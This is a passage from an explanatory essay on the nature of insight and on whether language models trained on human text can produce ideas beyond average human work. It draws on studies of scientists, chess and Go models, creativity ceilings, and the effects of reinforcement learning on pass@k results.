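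This also weakens the brain studies. Jung-Beeman and colleagues sorted solutions by whether people felt an insight, so the brain activity they found may accompany a quick, satisfying answer rather than a new view of a problem.

### The case for ordinary steps

The psychologist Robert Weisberg has argued since the 1980s that creative work is ordinary thinking, in which people build on what they know, notice what fails and adjust. One of his cases is the discovery of the double helix. Linus Pauling had recently found a helical structure in proteins by building models, and Watson and Crick borrowed both the idea of a helix and the method. Their first model of DNA had three strands with the backbones on the inside, and Rosalind Franklin quickly saw that it was wrong. Her X-ray data later helped them settle on two strands with the backbones on the outside. Watson then tried pairing each chemical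 base with its own kind, until a colleague told him that the textbooks showed the bases in the wrong form. With the shapes corrected, he rearranged cardboard cut-outs of them and found the pairs that fit.

Each step has an ordinary explanation, and the whole sequence produced one of the great insights of the century. But Watson remembered the last step as sudden, and almost any discovery looks like a series of sensible steps once we know where it ended. Weisberg's case is stronger against the idea that great insight requires a mysterious leap across the whole problem than against the idea that it involves small leaps along the way.

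Kevin Dunbar avoided the problem of hindsight by watching scientists at work. In the early 1990s he spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories, recording their weekly meetings. About half of the experimental results he followed were unexpected. The scientists usually blamed their methods first, and looked for a new theory only when the unexpected results continued. Much of the reasoning happened in groups, where colleagues questioned one another's interpretations. They often used analogies, but drew most of them from closely related biology rather than distant fields. When Dunbar later asked the scientists how they had reached a finding, they had often forgotten the analogies that helped them, which is another reason to distrust memoirs.

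What Dunbar observed in laboratories seems to fit Weisberg's account better than Poincaré's. But he could record only what people said, so a biologist's sudden insight in the shower would have appeared in his records as an ordinary remark at the next meeting.

A study of mathematicians suggests how both accounts could be partly true. Tabatabaeian, O'bi and colleagues (2025), in *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians' sudden insights*, filmed mathematicians working alone at blackboards on problems from the Putnam competition. They noted every shift of attention from one piece of writing to another, 4,653 in all, and marked 27 moments when someone said something like "Oh, I see!" They then scored how surprising each shift was, given what the mathematician had been doing recently:

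surprisal = −log₂ *P*(shift | recent behaviour)

Surprisal has the same formula as the penalty used to train a language model, apart from the base of the logarithm. A shift with a probability of one half scores 1, and a shift with a probability of 1 in 32 scores 5. Surprisal rose before the insights, meaning the mathematicians began connecting equations and diagrams in unusual ways before they said they understood anything.

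To explain how gradual change can feel sudden, Tabatabaeian and colleagues built a simple model in which understanding, *U*, runs from 0 (complete misconception) to 1 (complete understanding):

d*U*/d*t* = *γI* − *F*

*F* is the pull of the old idea, *I* is the drive towards a new one, and *γ* sets the strength of that drive. When *γ* is small, a person who starts to doubt the old idea soon returns to it. As *γ* slowly grows, the tendency to return weakens and understanding fluctuates more. At a critical value, the person can no longer stay with the old idea, and *U* rises sharply towards 1. The researchers do not offer this as a realistic picture of the mind, but it does show that a jump in understanding needs no separate process that switches on at that moment.

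*Insight problem solving is not that special* reaches a similar compromise in its full title, which adds that business is "not quite 'as usual'". That seems about right for small puzzles. There is much less evidence about great insights, because nobody's brain has been scanned during one.

### When physicists and writers have ideas

Gable and colleagues asked 72 physicists and 113 professional writers to report each night, for one or two weeks, their most important creative idea of the day and what they had been doing and thinking when it came. About a fifth of the ideas came while people were neither working nor thinking about the problem. The participants rated these ideas as no better or worse than the rest.

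Mind wandering did seem to help people who were stuck. In the first group, 26 per cent of ideas about stalled problems came during mind wandering, compared with 14 per cent of ideas about problems that were going well. In the second group, the figures were 20 and 9 per cent. This fits Poincaré's story of having an idea as he stepped onto a bus, although people spend so much of their lives away from work that a fifth of their ideas may be a small share for that much time.

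On the day they had the ideas, participants rated "aha" ideas between 0.7 and 1 point more important than other ideas on a seven-point scale. Three to six months later, their importance ratings for "aha" ideas had fallen by about 0.75 points more than those for other ideas, eliminating most or all of the difference. They still rated the "aha" ideas slightly more creative. A physicist's flash of insight is therefore a reason to look into an idea, but weak evidence that the idea will matter in six months.

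### How much human writing needs deep thought

Even if insights are made of ordinary steps, most ordinary thinking never produces one. In *Better Babblers*, the economist Robin Hanson (2017) argues that much of what people say hardly needs thought. He describes the ability to write as knowledge of which words go together. Low-order correlations link a word to one or two others, and a machine can learn them by counting. Higher-order correlations link more words at once, and the highest depend on a deep structure of concepts that simple correlations don't capture.

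Hanson had graded student essays for eighteen years and thought the typical student mostly learned the low-order kind. Such students knew which terms belonged together, but usually failed exam questions whose correct answer differed from the one the familiar words suggested. He called this kind of talk "babbling", a term he also applied to most polite conversation and many inspirational lectures.

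Two years later OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, and Sarah Constantin (2019), in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, thought it confirmed Hanson's view. Its sample texts read like real news stories and essays when she skimmed them, but stopped making sense when she concentrated. One story gave unicorns one horn and then four. She concluded that a machine could pass for a person on autopilot without being able to tell whether an argument makes sense. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023), in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"*, similarly writes that much of his own work feels like autocomplete. He finds this useful but distinguishes it from logical thinking.

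These are personal impressions. Several of Constantin's readers replied that they could easily judge someone's intelligence from a conversation, and she conceded that her experience was probably less universal than she had assumed. A dull sentence also doesn't prove shallow thinking. Someone who asks after a friend's sick mother may say something predictable while remembering the diagnosis and deciding not to mention it.

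In one sense, a machine could match most human text and still lack the capacity for insight. If 95 per cent of sentences need only shallow patterns, a system that has learned only those patterns could do well on that 95 per cent and fail on all the rest, and its average score would barely drop.

GPT-2 matched human text only for readers who were skimming. A real press release about an animal keeps the number of horns the same throughout, even if its author was bored. To match ordinary writing under careful reading, a machine has to keep track of facts and follow arguments, which is much of what Hanson and Constantin thought was missing. Constantin wrote that machine learning at the time generally couldn't do explicit reasoning, and she was right about GPT-2. Current models can sustain an argument through a long mathematical proof.

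Hanson and Constantin also made a different distinction from the one between routine thought and insight. An accountant who concentrates all day on a difficult audit is thinking carefully but may never have a new idea. Likewise, a machine could learn to reason carefully from the large body of competent human work and still seldom produce an insight. Hanson's exam method would be a fair way to test for this, by giving the machine problems on which the familiar approach leads to the wrong answer.

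### Hidden steps and machines

If insight consists of ordinary steps plus selection, more capable AI systems should have more of it. The increase could be steep even if they think in the same way and only make fewer mistakes. Suppose an idea depends on 20 steps that must all go right. A system that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will reach the idea in about 12 per cent of its attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it will succeed in about 82 per cent.

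If insight depends on a process that leaves no trace in text, a system that learns by imitating text may miss that process. People often can't describe how they reached an idea, so they can't write it down. In *Where Does Eureka Come From?*, solvers received helpful hints that they couldn't report afterwards. The hints nearly doubled the odds of their describing a correct answer as a sudden insight. Einstein's images never appeared in writing either, and a published proof would not include the mathematicians' restless pointing at the blackboard.

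A model might learn to have insights even if nobody has written down how people reach them. To predict *apple* after *pine*, *crab* and *sauce*, it needs some way of finding the answer. Reinforcement learning depends even less on written solutions, so it might lead a model to develop its own process, giving it insight without making it humanlike.

Text may most often leave out what happens before an insight. Scientists publish the theory that worked, but seldom describe the months they spent on a bad assumption or the moment they gave it up. The papers used to train a model contain thousands of correct answers for every honest account of someone changing their mind.

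## Whether learning from human text limits a system to the average

Training on far more ordinary writing than great ideas does not necessarily limit a language model to average output, although a narrower version of that claim has been proved mathematically.

### Why a text predictor doesn't learn the average

A language model learns a distribution, meaning how probable each continuation is after a given passage. Texts such as a soup recipe and a proof about prime numbers can't be averaged, and a model that tried to average them would predict both badly. This contradicts the composer Anthony Brandt's (2024) claim that language models "remain committed to mean outcomes" because those are the most likely to succeed.

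The training penalty is lowest when the model gets this whole distribution right. Suppose people follow a certain phrase with one word 90 per cent of the time, another 9 per cent and a third 1 per cent. If the model gives these words probabilities of *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, its average penalty is

−(0.90 log *q*₁ + 0.09 log *q*₂ + 0.01 log *q*₃)

The average penalty is about 0.36 when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If the model puts 99 per cent on the usual word and half a per cent on each of the others, the average rises to about 0.54, because the penalty is much larger each time one of the rarer words appears. A perfect predictor would therefore write the rarest word one time in a hundred, as people do. If one human essay in ten thousand on some subject is brilliant, about one in ten thousand of the model's essays on it would be too.

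The context changes these odds, because a mediocre second half is unlikely to follow the first half of a brilliant essay. A good predictor therefore has to infer how able the author is. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, found this on a small scale. His model learned only to predict the next character in records of chess games. He could use its internal activity to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050, significantly better than he could with an untrained network. He suggests that this estimate of skill influences the model's predicted moves.

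The most likely text isn't average either. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 60. Similarly, a program that always picks a model's most likely next word can produce text more monotonous than human writing, even if the model has learned the distribution of human text perfectly. Brandt's description is more accurate for this way of choosing words than for the model itself.

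Real chatbots don't match the human distribution, though. The University of Essex's *Study shows AI creativity may have peaked* (2025) reports that language models beat the average person on creativity tests, but that only 0.28 per cent of their answers reached the level of the top 10 per cent of human ones. A model that matched the human distribution would have reached that level 10 per cent of the time. Post-training may partly explain the shortfall, but imperfect prediction could have the same effect.

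### How little a rare passage counts in training

A perfect predictor would give great ideas the right probability, but real training may never produce one. Training averages the model's prediction penalty over all the text, so errors on rare passages have little effect on it. If one passage in a million contains a great insight, and the model's penalty on those passages is 5 higher than it needs to be, the average rises by only 0.000005.

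Even this exaggerates the effect, because most of the words in a great paper are ordinary. If only 2 per cent of them depend on the insight, and the model does badly only on those, the average rises by 0.0000001. An improvement of 0.001 on everything else, perhaps from predicting commas slightly better, changes the average 10,000 times as much.

Training therefore puts almost no direct pressure on a model to learn a rare insight. The model may still learn something useful from the rest of the text, and Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured how much. In one experiment, they trained chess models without ever correcting their predictions of the moves players make when in check, which happens in about 7 per cent of positions. The moves still appeared in the models' input.

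One such model ranked the legal replies to check almost as well as a normally trained model. When there were at least two legal replies, its top-ranked legal reply matched the player's move 64 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the normal model and 30 per cent by chance. But it also put about half of its probability on illegal moves that ignored the check, while the normal model put 2 per cent on them.

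Marosi and Antal also tried keeping a fraction *f* of the corrections. The odds that a model would give to a legal escape closely followed

odds with a fraction *f* = *f* × odds with all + (1 − *f*) × odds with none

Suppose the odds are 49 to 1 with all the corrections and 1 to 1 with none. Keeping a tenth of them gives odds of 5.8 to 1, or about 85 per cent. Keeping a thousandth gives about 51 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for none. For a skill with hardly any examples, performance depends almost entirely on what the system learns from other text.

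The model learned from ordinary chess positions which moves are good, but it mostly missed that a check overrides every other plan, which those positions don't teach. Just as it learned good moves, a model could arrive at an insight that extends a field's standard knowledge. It would probably be harder for a model to reach an insight that breaks a rule all the other writing follows.

More capable models had a larger deficit from the missing corrections but needed less data to make it up. When Marosi and Antal restored the corrections, their most advanced chess models learned the skill with less than 8 per cent of the data an untrained model needed, even by a strict count. A capable model might therefore learn a great deal from the few examples of insight it sees.

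### Asking for a person who doesn't exist

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, whether predicting text could ever surpass human performance. Sutskever replied that one could ask a good enough model what a person with "great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do. He argued that predicting text well enough requires understanding whatever produced it, including people's thoughts and feelings. A model that learned from the data of regular people how their characteristics shape their behaviour could, he said, guess what someone with far greater mental ability would do, even though such a person might not exist. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

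Asking a model for a particular level of skill works within the range of its training data. Maia-2, a network that predicts human chess moves, takes a player's rating as an input. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) collects over a million positions in which Maia-2 switches from a blunder to the best move as that rating goes up. But its top setting covers everyone rated 2000 or more, so nobody can ask it for a player better than all the ones it learned from.

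Beyond that range, training never corrects a wrong guess, because there is no text by the imagined genius to compare it with. The text that does exist may also be misleading. Novelists and screenwriters who aren't geniuses wrote many of the descriptions of genius. And most documents that announce a revolutionary theory of gravity are probably by cranks, so a perfect predictor should predict nonsense after such an announcement.

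A prompt can also ask for a result instead of a person. If the records of chess games name the winner first, a user can start a record with a win for White and let the model fill in the moves. The probability of a good move then becomes

*P*(good | win) = *P*(good) × *P*(win | good)/*P*(win)

Suppose players find the good move 10 per cent of the time and then win 80 per cent of those games, but win only 50 per cent after any other move. They win 53 per cent overall, so asking a model trained on their games for a win raises the probability of the good move from 10 to about 15 per cent. Over a whole game, such gains could add up. But if nobody in the training data would ever play the good move, asking for a win leaves its probability at zero. The model could then find the move only by generalising from what it has learned about other positions.

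Sutskever has since expressed doubts about that ability. In November 2025, by then running a new company, he told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. The first practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, while the second practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever said that models are more like the first. He didn't think evolution could fully explain the human advantage, because people also learn mathematics and programming well, and neither existed for most of our history.

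This doesn't refute Sutskever's earlier argument, because a model can learn inefficiently and still learn a great deal, and the student who practised for 10,000 hours did become one of the best. But generalising from ordinary people to an extraordinary one is very demanding, and he gave no evidence in either interview that models can do it.

### When predicting is harder than writing

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a different argument in his essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists the products of pairs of primes, each followed by the primes themselves, such as 8,633, 89, 97. The author only had to pick two primes and multiply them. A model that has read as far as 8,633 has to factor it to predict what comes next, and for very large numbers factoring is far harder than multiplying.

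The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, which the scientists didn't know until they had done it. Predicting those results well would require more knowledge of nature than the scientists had when they started. Yudkowsky concluded that predicting text can require more intelligence than even the smartest person who ever wrote on the internet had.

He was right that the task is hard, but a hard task doesn't guarantee an able system. One reader of the essay replied with a version of rock, paper, scissors in which you see an encrypted copy of your opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a player who ignores the message still wins a third of the time, and training might well get no further. A language model can similarly spread its probability over all the plausible digits in the list of primes. This raises its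 loss slightly on one page and hardly affects the average.

Another reply to the essay raised the question of where a model's ability comes from. A model might predict the outcome of an experiment directly, from patterns that no person has noticed, or it might predict, step by step, how a scientist would reason about the outcome. A model that mostly predicts scientists' reasoning has learned its methods from people, though it may apply them more reliably than they do.

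Yudkowsky also argued that a model's output can understate its ability. He compared a predictor to an actress who knows a man well enough to predict his mistakes. She can act out those mistakes without being prone to them herself.

Jiao and colleagues tested something close to this with Maia-2. They looked at positions in which it blunders when set to a weak player's rating but finds the best move when set to a strong player's. They used simple classifiers to read 172 facts about the board, such as whether a piece was under threat, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96 per cent accurate on average, and their accuracy was almost the same at every rating. They then retrained only the network's final layer, which turns this activity into a move. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent.

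Maia-2 represented much of what a strong player would notice, even while playing like a weak one. Its design makes this less surprising, because the first part of the network processes the board without the rating. Because Jiao and colleagues trained the new layer on moves that Maia-2 already found at its top rating setting, they uncovered hidden skill up to that level but could not have found any beyond it.

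### How a model can beat its teachers

A predictor can outperform everyone it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models on records of human chess games without giving them the rules. Each model saw only games by players rated up to a set limit, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500. The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against a standard chess program. At a temperature close to zero, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, but the model with a limit of 1500 did not outperform the players it learned from.

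Zhang and colleagues proved that, under simplified conditions, a low temperature is necessary for this. Suppose *k* experts all answer the same questions equally often, and expert *i* gives the answer *y* to the question *x* with probability *fᵢ*(*y*|*x*). A perfect predictor learns the mixture

*f*(*y*|*x*) = [*f*₁(*y*|*x*) + … + *f*ₖ(*y*|*x*)]/*k*

Sampling at a temperature of 1 is like picking an expert at random for every answer. The model's expected score is therefore the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's. If three experts would score 40, 50 and 60 on a test, the model would score 50 on average. The model is average in this sense, though its answers vary as much as the experts' do.

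A lower temperature gives more weight to whichever answer the experts favour, which amounts to a vote. If *n* advisers make independent mistakes and each is right with probability *p*, the chance that a majority is right is

the sum of [*n*!/(*m*!(*n* − *m*)!)] × *pᵐ*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵐ over every *m* greater than *n*/2

where *m* is the number who are right. Take three advisers who are each right 60 per cent of the time. All three are right 21.6 per cent of the time and exactly two are right 43.2 per cent of the time, so the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. With 101 such advisers, it is right about 98 per cent of the time.

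Weak chess players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder, and they don't all make the same one. Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the temperature helped a lot in a few positions rather than a little in most, as we would expect if it mainly removed blunders. They suspect that the third model failed to improve because better players' mistakes are less varied. Occasional blunders may explain the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not all of the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. The variety of moves in their data did fall as ratings rose, although they could measure it only in common positions.

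### When most people are wrong

Voting fails when most people are wrong. If 101 advisers answer a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time. If one adviser in a thousand has the right answer and the other 999 share the same wrong one, the majority is wrong.

A rare right answer can still get the most votes if the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose a question has 20 possible answers, one expert in ten knows the right one, and the others guess at random. The right answer gets about 14.5 per cent of the votes and each wrong one about 4.5 per cent. But great insights tend to come on questions where most people make the same error. Most astronomers before Copernicus, for example, agreed that the earth lay at the centre of the universe.

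The low temperature that lets a model outperform the people it learned from also suppresses rare insights. Suppose a model gives the right idea a probability of one in a thousand and a popular mistake almost all the rest. At a temperature of 1, it will produce the right idea about once in a thousand attempts, but at 0.5 only about once in a million. Zhang and colleagues said that removing errors is no evidence that a model can produce "novel solutions" beyond human experts.

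Voting can also fail when all the votes come from one model, because it can only select an answer that the model produces. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave three openly available models 150 questions from mathematics competitions and collected 16 responses to each. The most common answer was right 78.4 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 responses in only 43 per cent of cases, so even a perfect judge choosing between them could have corrected fewer than half of the mistakes. Eight more attempts by the same model rarely changed the result. In the hardest cases, the model may almost never produce the right answer.

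### Combining what different people know

Models can also outperform the experts they learn from by means other than voting. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this using facts about invented people and places, which could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. Simulated experts who each knew part of this invented world wrote the training text.

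A model can outperform every expert it learns from if the experts write mostly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. In one experiment, each expert was right about only 1 per cent of the facts, but the model got nearly all of them right, provided that there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

The views of a tiny minority can prevail in a language model's output if that minority writes most of the text on its subject. This helps explain why a model can describe relativity correctly when most people can't. But physicists write about relativity because Einstein published it, and a model trained on everything written before 1905 would have had no specialists in relativity to learn from.

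Skill generalisation, as Abreu and colleagues call it, comes closer to having a new idea. One expert might know which town a person was born in and another might know who founded that town, while no expert knows who founded the person's birthplace. The model learned the separate facts almost perfectly, but at first it answered only 34 per cent of the questions that combined two experts' knowledge correctly. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing a common answer of the right type, scored 20 per cent. The model's accuracy rose above 60 per cent when it wrote out the intermediate step.

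This is a very small example of what Boden called combinational creativity, and an easy one, because the question already specifies which facts to combine. Nobody told William Harvey to think of pumps when he studied the heart. Abreu and colleagues also note that their account doesn't cover "skill discovery", which presumably means developing a skill that none of the teachers had.

There is some evidence that models can apply familiar rules in situations missing from their training data. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes models that correctly applied some of the rules of chess on boards qualitatively different from any in their training. This goes beyond copying, but the models were applying existing rules, not new ones.

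People can help a machine learn something they can't do themselves, because they can often tell what is going wrong. In Song, Mittal and Jain (2026), *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, operators steering robots by remote control succeeded at most once in ten attempts at tasks such as moving a plate of tomatoes without spilling any. But they could easily name their mistakes, such as tilting the plate too far. An AI coding system turned likely mistakes into limits on the robot's movements and revised the limits after studying recorded attempts. With these limits in place, the operators succeeded 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and robots trained on the recordings succeeded 60 to 70 per cent of the time without an operator.

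Human writing also contains plenty of criticism. A reviewer who could never write a great novel may still explain well why a particular one is dull. A model could learn from such criticism to recognise good ideas that the critics couldn't have come up with.

### Cropley's ceiling on AI creativity

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation at the University of South Australia, has made the most explicit argument for a limit. In *The Cat Sat on the xxx?*, he calculated the maximum creativity of any language model and placed it at the boundary between amateur and professional creativity.

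Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, explains the calculation. Cropley defined creativity as novelty times effectiveness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. He argued that a language model makes its output effective by choosing probable words, which are also the least novel. To complete "The cat sat on the", "mat" makes sense but is entirely expected, while "red wrench" is unexpected but makes no sense. He therefore treated novelty as 1 minus effectiveness, *E*, which gives

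creativity = *E* × (1 − *E*)

The result is zero when *E* is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.25 when *E* is 0.5. In a University of South Australia announcement (2025), Cropley said a skilled artist can occasionally produce something truly original and effective, but an LLM "never will."

The algebra is correct, but the premise assumes the conclusion. If novelty and effectiveness always add to 1, nothing can score highly on both, whoever made it. *On the Origin of Species* would score at most 0.25 for creativity. Cropley applies the trade-off only to language models, because they choose words by probability. But a word's probability reflects how often people would write it there, which is different from how well it works.

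Simonton also multiplied originality by usefulness, but he let the two vary separately, so a few ideas could score highly on both. A test in *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) likewise allows answers to be high in both. The model must give ten words that differ widely in meaning but are all relevant to a cue word.

Cropley's example also concerns the last word of a short sentence, so no later text can build on an unusual choice. In a longer text, one unlikely choice can make everything after it more predictable. A chemist might surprise readers by proposing that a chain of carbon atoms can close into a ring, and the rest of the paper could then follow in predictable steps. Most of its words would score low for novelty, although the paper could change chemistry.

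Even the comparison with human amateurs depends on an arbitrary scale. If Cropley had used the square root of the product of novelty and effectiveness, a common way to combine two scores, the same trade-off would have peaked at 0.5 instead of 0.25.

Still, there is some truth in the trade-off. PsyPost's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* reports that Wenger and Kenett raised the temperature of several models to get more varied answers, and soon got gibberish. Cropley's argument would be stronger if raising the temperature were the only way to make a model more original.

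But his calculation assumes simple sampling, so it doesn't cover generating thousands of outputs and keeping the best. In Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?*, the technology executive James Lei says creativity is "generation plus selection against a purpose". Reinforcement learning can also make effective answers more likely, even if people rarely write them.

Mathematics now provides a counterexample to Cropley's "never", because a correct proof of an open conjecture is both new and completely effective. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which professional mathematicians had failed to settle since 1859, and the computer checks collected by Rubinstein found no errors in the proof. Claude still chooses each piece of text by probability, like the models Cropley analysed. If he replied that reinforcement learning makes Claude a different kind of system,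 his ceiling would not apply to the models people now use. His prediction may hold up better for novels, since no program can check whether a novel is great.

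## How training and search change the odds of a rare idea

A language model that very rarely produces an idea will probably produce it if it makes enough attempts. Reinforcement learning can make the idea more likely on each attempt. Both methods need a checker to pick out the good idea. Reinforcement learning can also make some other good ideas rarer.

### Repeated attempts and the checker

If a model has a probability *p* of producing an idea in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts produces it is

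1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of finding the idea, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. When *p* is 1 in 10,000, the chance of finding the idea is 63 per cent after 10,000 attempts and 99 per cent after about 46,000. When *p* is one in a million, it takes about 4.6 million attempts to reach 99 per cent. Failed attempts take a computer little time, and AI work on the zeta function went through 650 failed ideas.

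A good idea is of no use until somebody recognises it, though. Suppose a checker accepts every good idea but also wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the bad ones. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, a million attempts contain about 100 good ideas and 999,900 bad ones. The checker accepts all 100 good ones along with about 9,999 bad ones, so only about 1 per cent of what it accepts is good. In general, if it wrongly accepts a fraction *f* of bad ideas,

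share of accepted ideas that are good = *p*/[*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

For half of the accepted ideas to be good, *f* has to be about as small as *p*, so rarer ideas need a better checker.

A second checker that also wrongly accepts 1 per cent of bad ideas would reduce *f* to 1 in 10,000, but only if the two checkers made independent mistakes. Two AI reviewers trained on similar text would probably wrongly accept many of the same bad ideas. A program that checks proofs in Lean accepts almost no false ones, which is a large part of why repeated attempts work so well in mathematics. An expert judging new theories of consciousness makes more mistakes and works much more slowly. At an hour each, the expert would need about five years of full-time work to read the 10,099 accepted ideas.

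### How AlphaGo found move 37

AlphaGo's move 37, from its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, shows that search can find something people would almost never try.

Google DeepMind built AlphaGo with two neural networks. The policy network learned from about 30 million positions in human games to predict the next move, so it gave every legal move a probability. According to Envisioning's *Move 37*, this network estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37. AlphaGo then played against earlier versions of itself, and the value network learned from such games to predict the winner from a given position.

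During a real game, AlphaGo used both networks to search through possible continuations. *Seoul · 2016-03-10 Game 2 · Move 37 AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol*, an online demonstration, breaks the search into four steps:

1. Follow the most promising moves from the current position until the search reaches a position it hasn't examined.
2. Add that position to the tree of possibilities, with the policy network's probability for the move that led there.
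3. Use the value network to estimate who would win from it.
4. Use this estimate to update the average result of every move along the path.

AlphaGo repeated these steps tens of thousands of times and then played the move it had tried most often. In the first step, it followed the move with the highest score:

score = *Q* + *cP*√*N*/(1 + *n*)

*Q* is the move's average result so far, *P* is the probability the policy network gives the move, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *N* is the total number of times the search has tried any move from that position. The constant *c* controls how much the search explores.

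A low *P* delays a move without ruling it out. If two moves have the same *Q*, the search tries the one with a *P* of 50 per cent about 5,000 times before it first tries the one with a *P* of 1 in 10,000. After that, the unlikely move's score depends increasingly on its results. If the value network keeps predicting wins from this move, its *Q* rises and the search returns to it more often.

AlphaGo could play move 37 because it estimated how good a move was separately from how likely a person was to play it. Cropley derives his ceiling on AI creativity by treating novelty and quality as opposites. Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's opponent, said he had thought it merely calculated probabilities until he saw the move.

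*Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that AlphaGo's training involved several sources of randomness, so a second AlphaGo trained in the same way might not have played move 37.

DeepMind also found that the search worked better with the policy network trained on human games than with a stronger one trained further by self-play. Its researchers suspected that human players consider a wider range of good moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

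A later version, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and learned without any human games. This worked because a Go player has at most a few hundred legal moves on each turn and every game has a clear winner under the rules. A language model that started from random text would practically never write a correct proof, so there would be nothing to reward. Developers therefore start with a model trained on human writing, which makes success possible but also determines most of what the model tries.

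### Whether reinforcement learning adds new solutions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or just makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. They measured the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts (pass@*k*). If training only makes existing solutions more likely, the base model should catch up with the trained one as *k* grows.

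The base models caught up with the trained ones and usually overtook them. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and tested it on 821 competition problems that weren't used in training.

| Stage of training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
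| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 within 1,024 attempts. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve any given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the model could guess and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest ones left. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of six such problems, leaving out an ambiguous case, and the trained model had at least one for four of six. Programming tests, which are much harder to pass by luck, showed the same pattern.

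The way reinforcement learning works helps explain this. In a common method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training raises or lowers the probability of each attempt according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward)/standard deviation of the group's rewards

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. With 16 attempts per group, an idea with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears in only 0.16 per cent of groups, so training would hardly ever be able to reward it.

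Researchers at the chip company Nvidia reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2025 with ProRL, a method that continues reinforcement learning for thousands of steps. They reported that it let a small model solve problems its base model could not. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the gains came on two-dimensional puzzles made of letters.

Several of ProRL's developers then took part in a much larger comparison, *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which covered about 3,400 questions with up to 16,384 attempts at each. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but it never solved 175 that the base model did. Some of both the gains and the losses could be due to chance, since a model may solve a very hard problem in one batch of attempts and miss it in the next. Chance is less likely to explain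 why losses outnumbered gains by more than three to one.

ProRL's gains were still useful. On hard puzzles about colouring networks, the trained model got 96 per cent right on its first attempt, against 12 per cent for the base model. Both models solved all of these puzzles within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL stayed ahead however many attempts Wu and colleagues allowed.

More attempts during training may prevent some of the losses. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps with 16 attempts per problem. It began improving again when they raised the number of attempts to 512. They argue that rewarding the correct answers in a small group of attempts can take probability away from correct answers outside the group, and that larger groups leave out fewer. An idea with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear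 in about 5 per cent of groups of 512, roughly 30 times as often as in groups of 16.

### When training makes a model worse

Some of the reported losses may not be real. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, re-examined nine publicly available models and found reasonable statistical evidence that the base model overtook the trained one in only one case. Even that evidence disappeared after correcting for multiple comparisons. Length limits also distorted the results. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model reached the limit on 31 per cent of its answers, compared with 12 per cent for the trained version.

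Yang then tested four trained models on 1,060 new competition problems with a limit four times as long. The two smaller ones, including ProRL, fell behind their base model. ProRL was 11.4 percentage points ahead when allowed one attempt but 2.1 points behind when allowed 128. The two larger models showed no clear loss.

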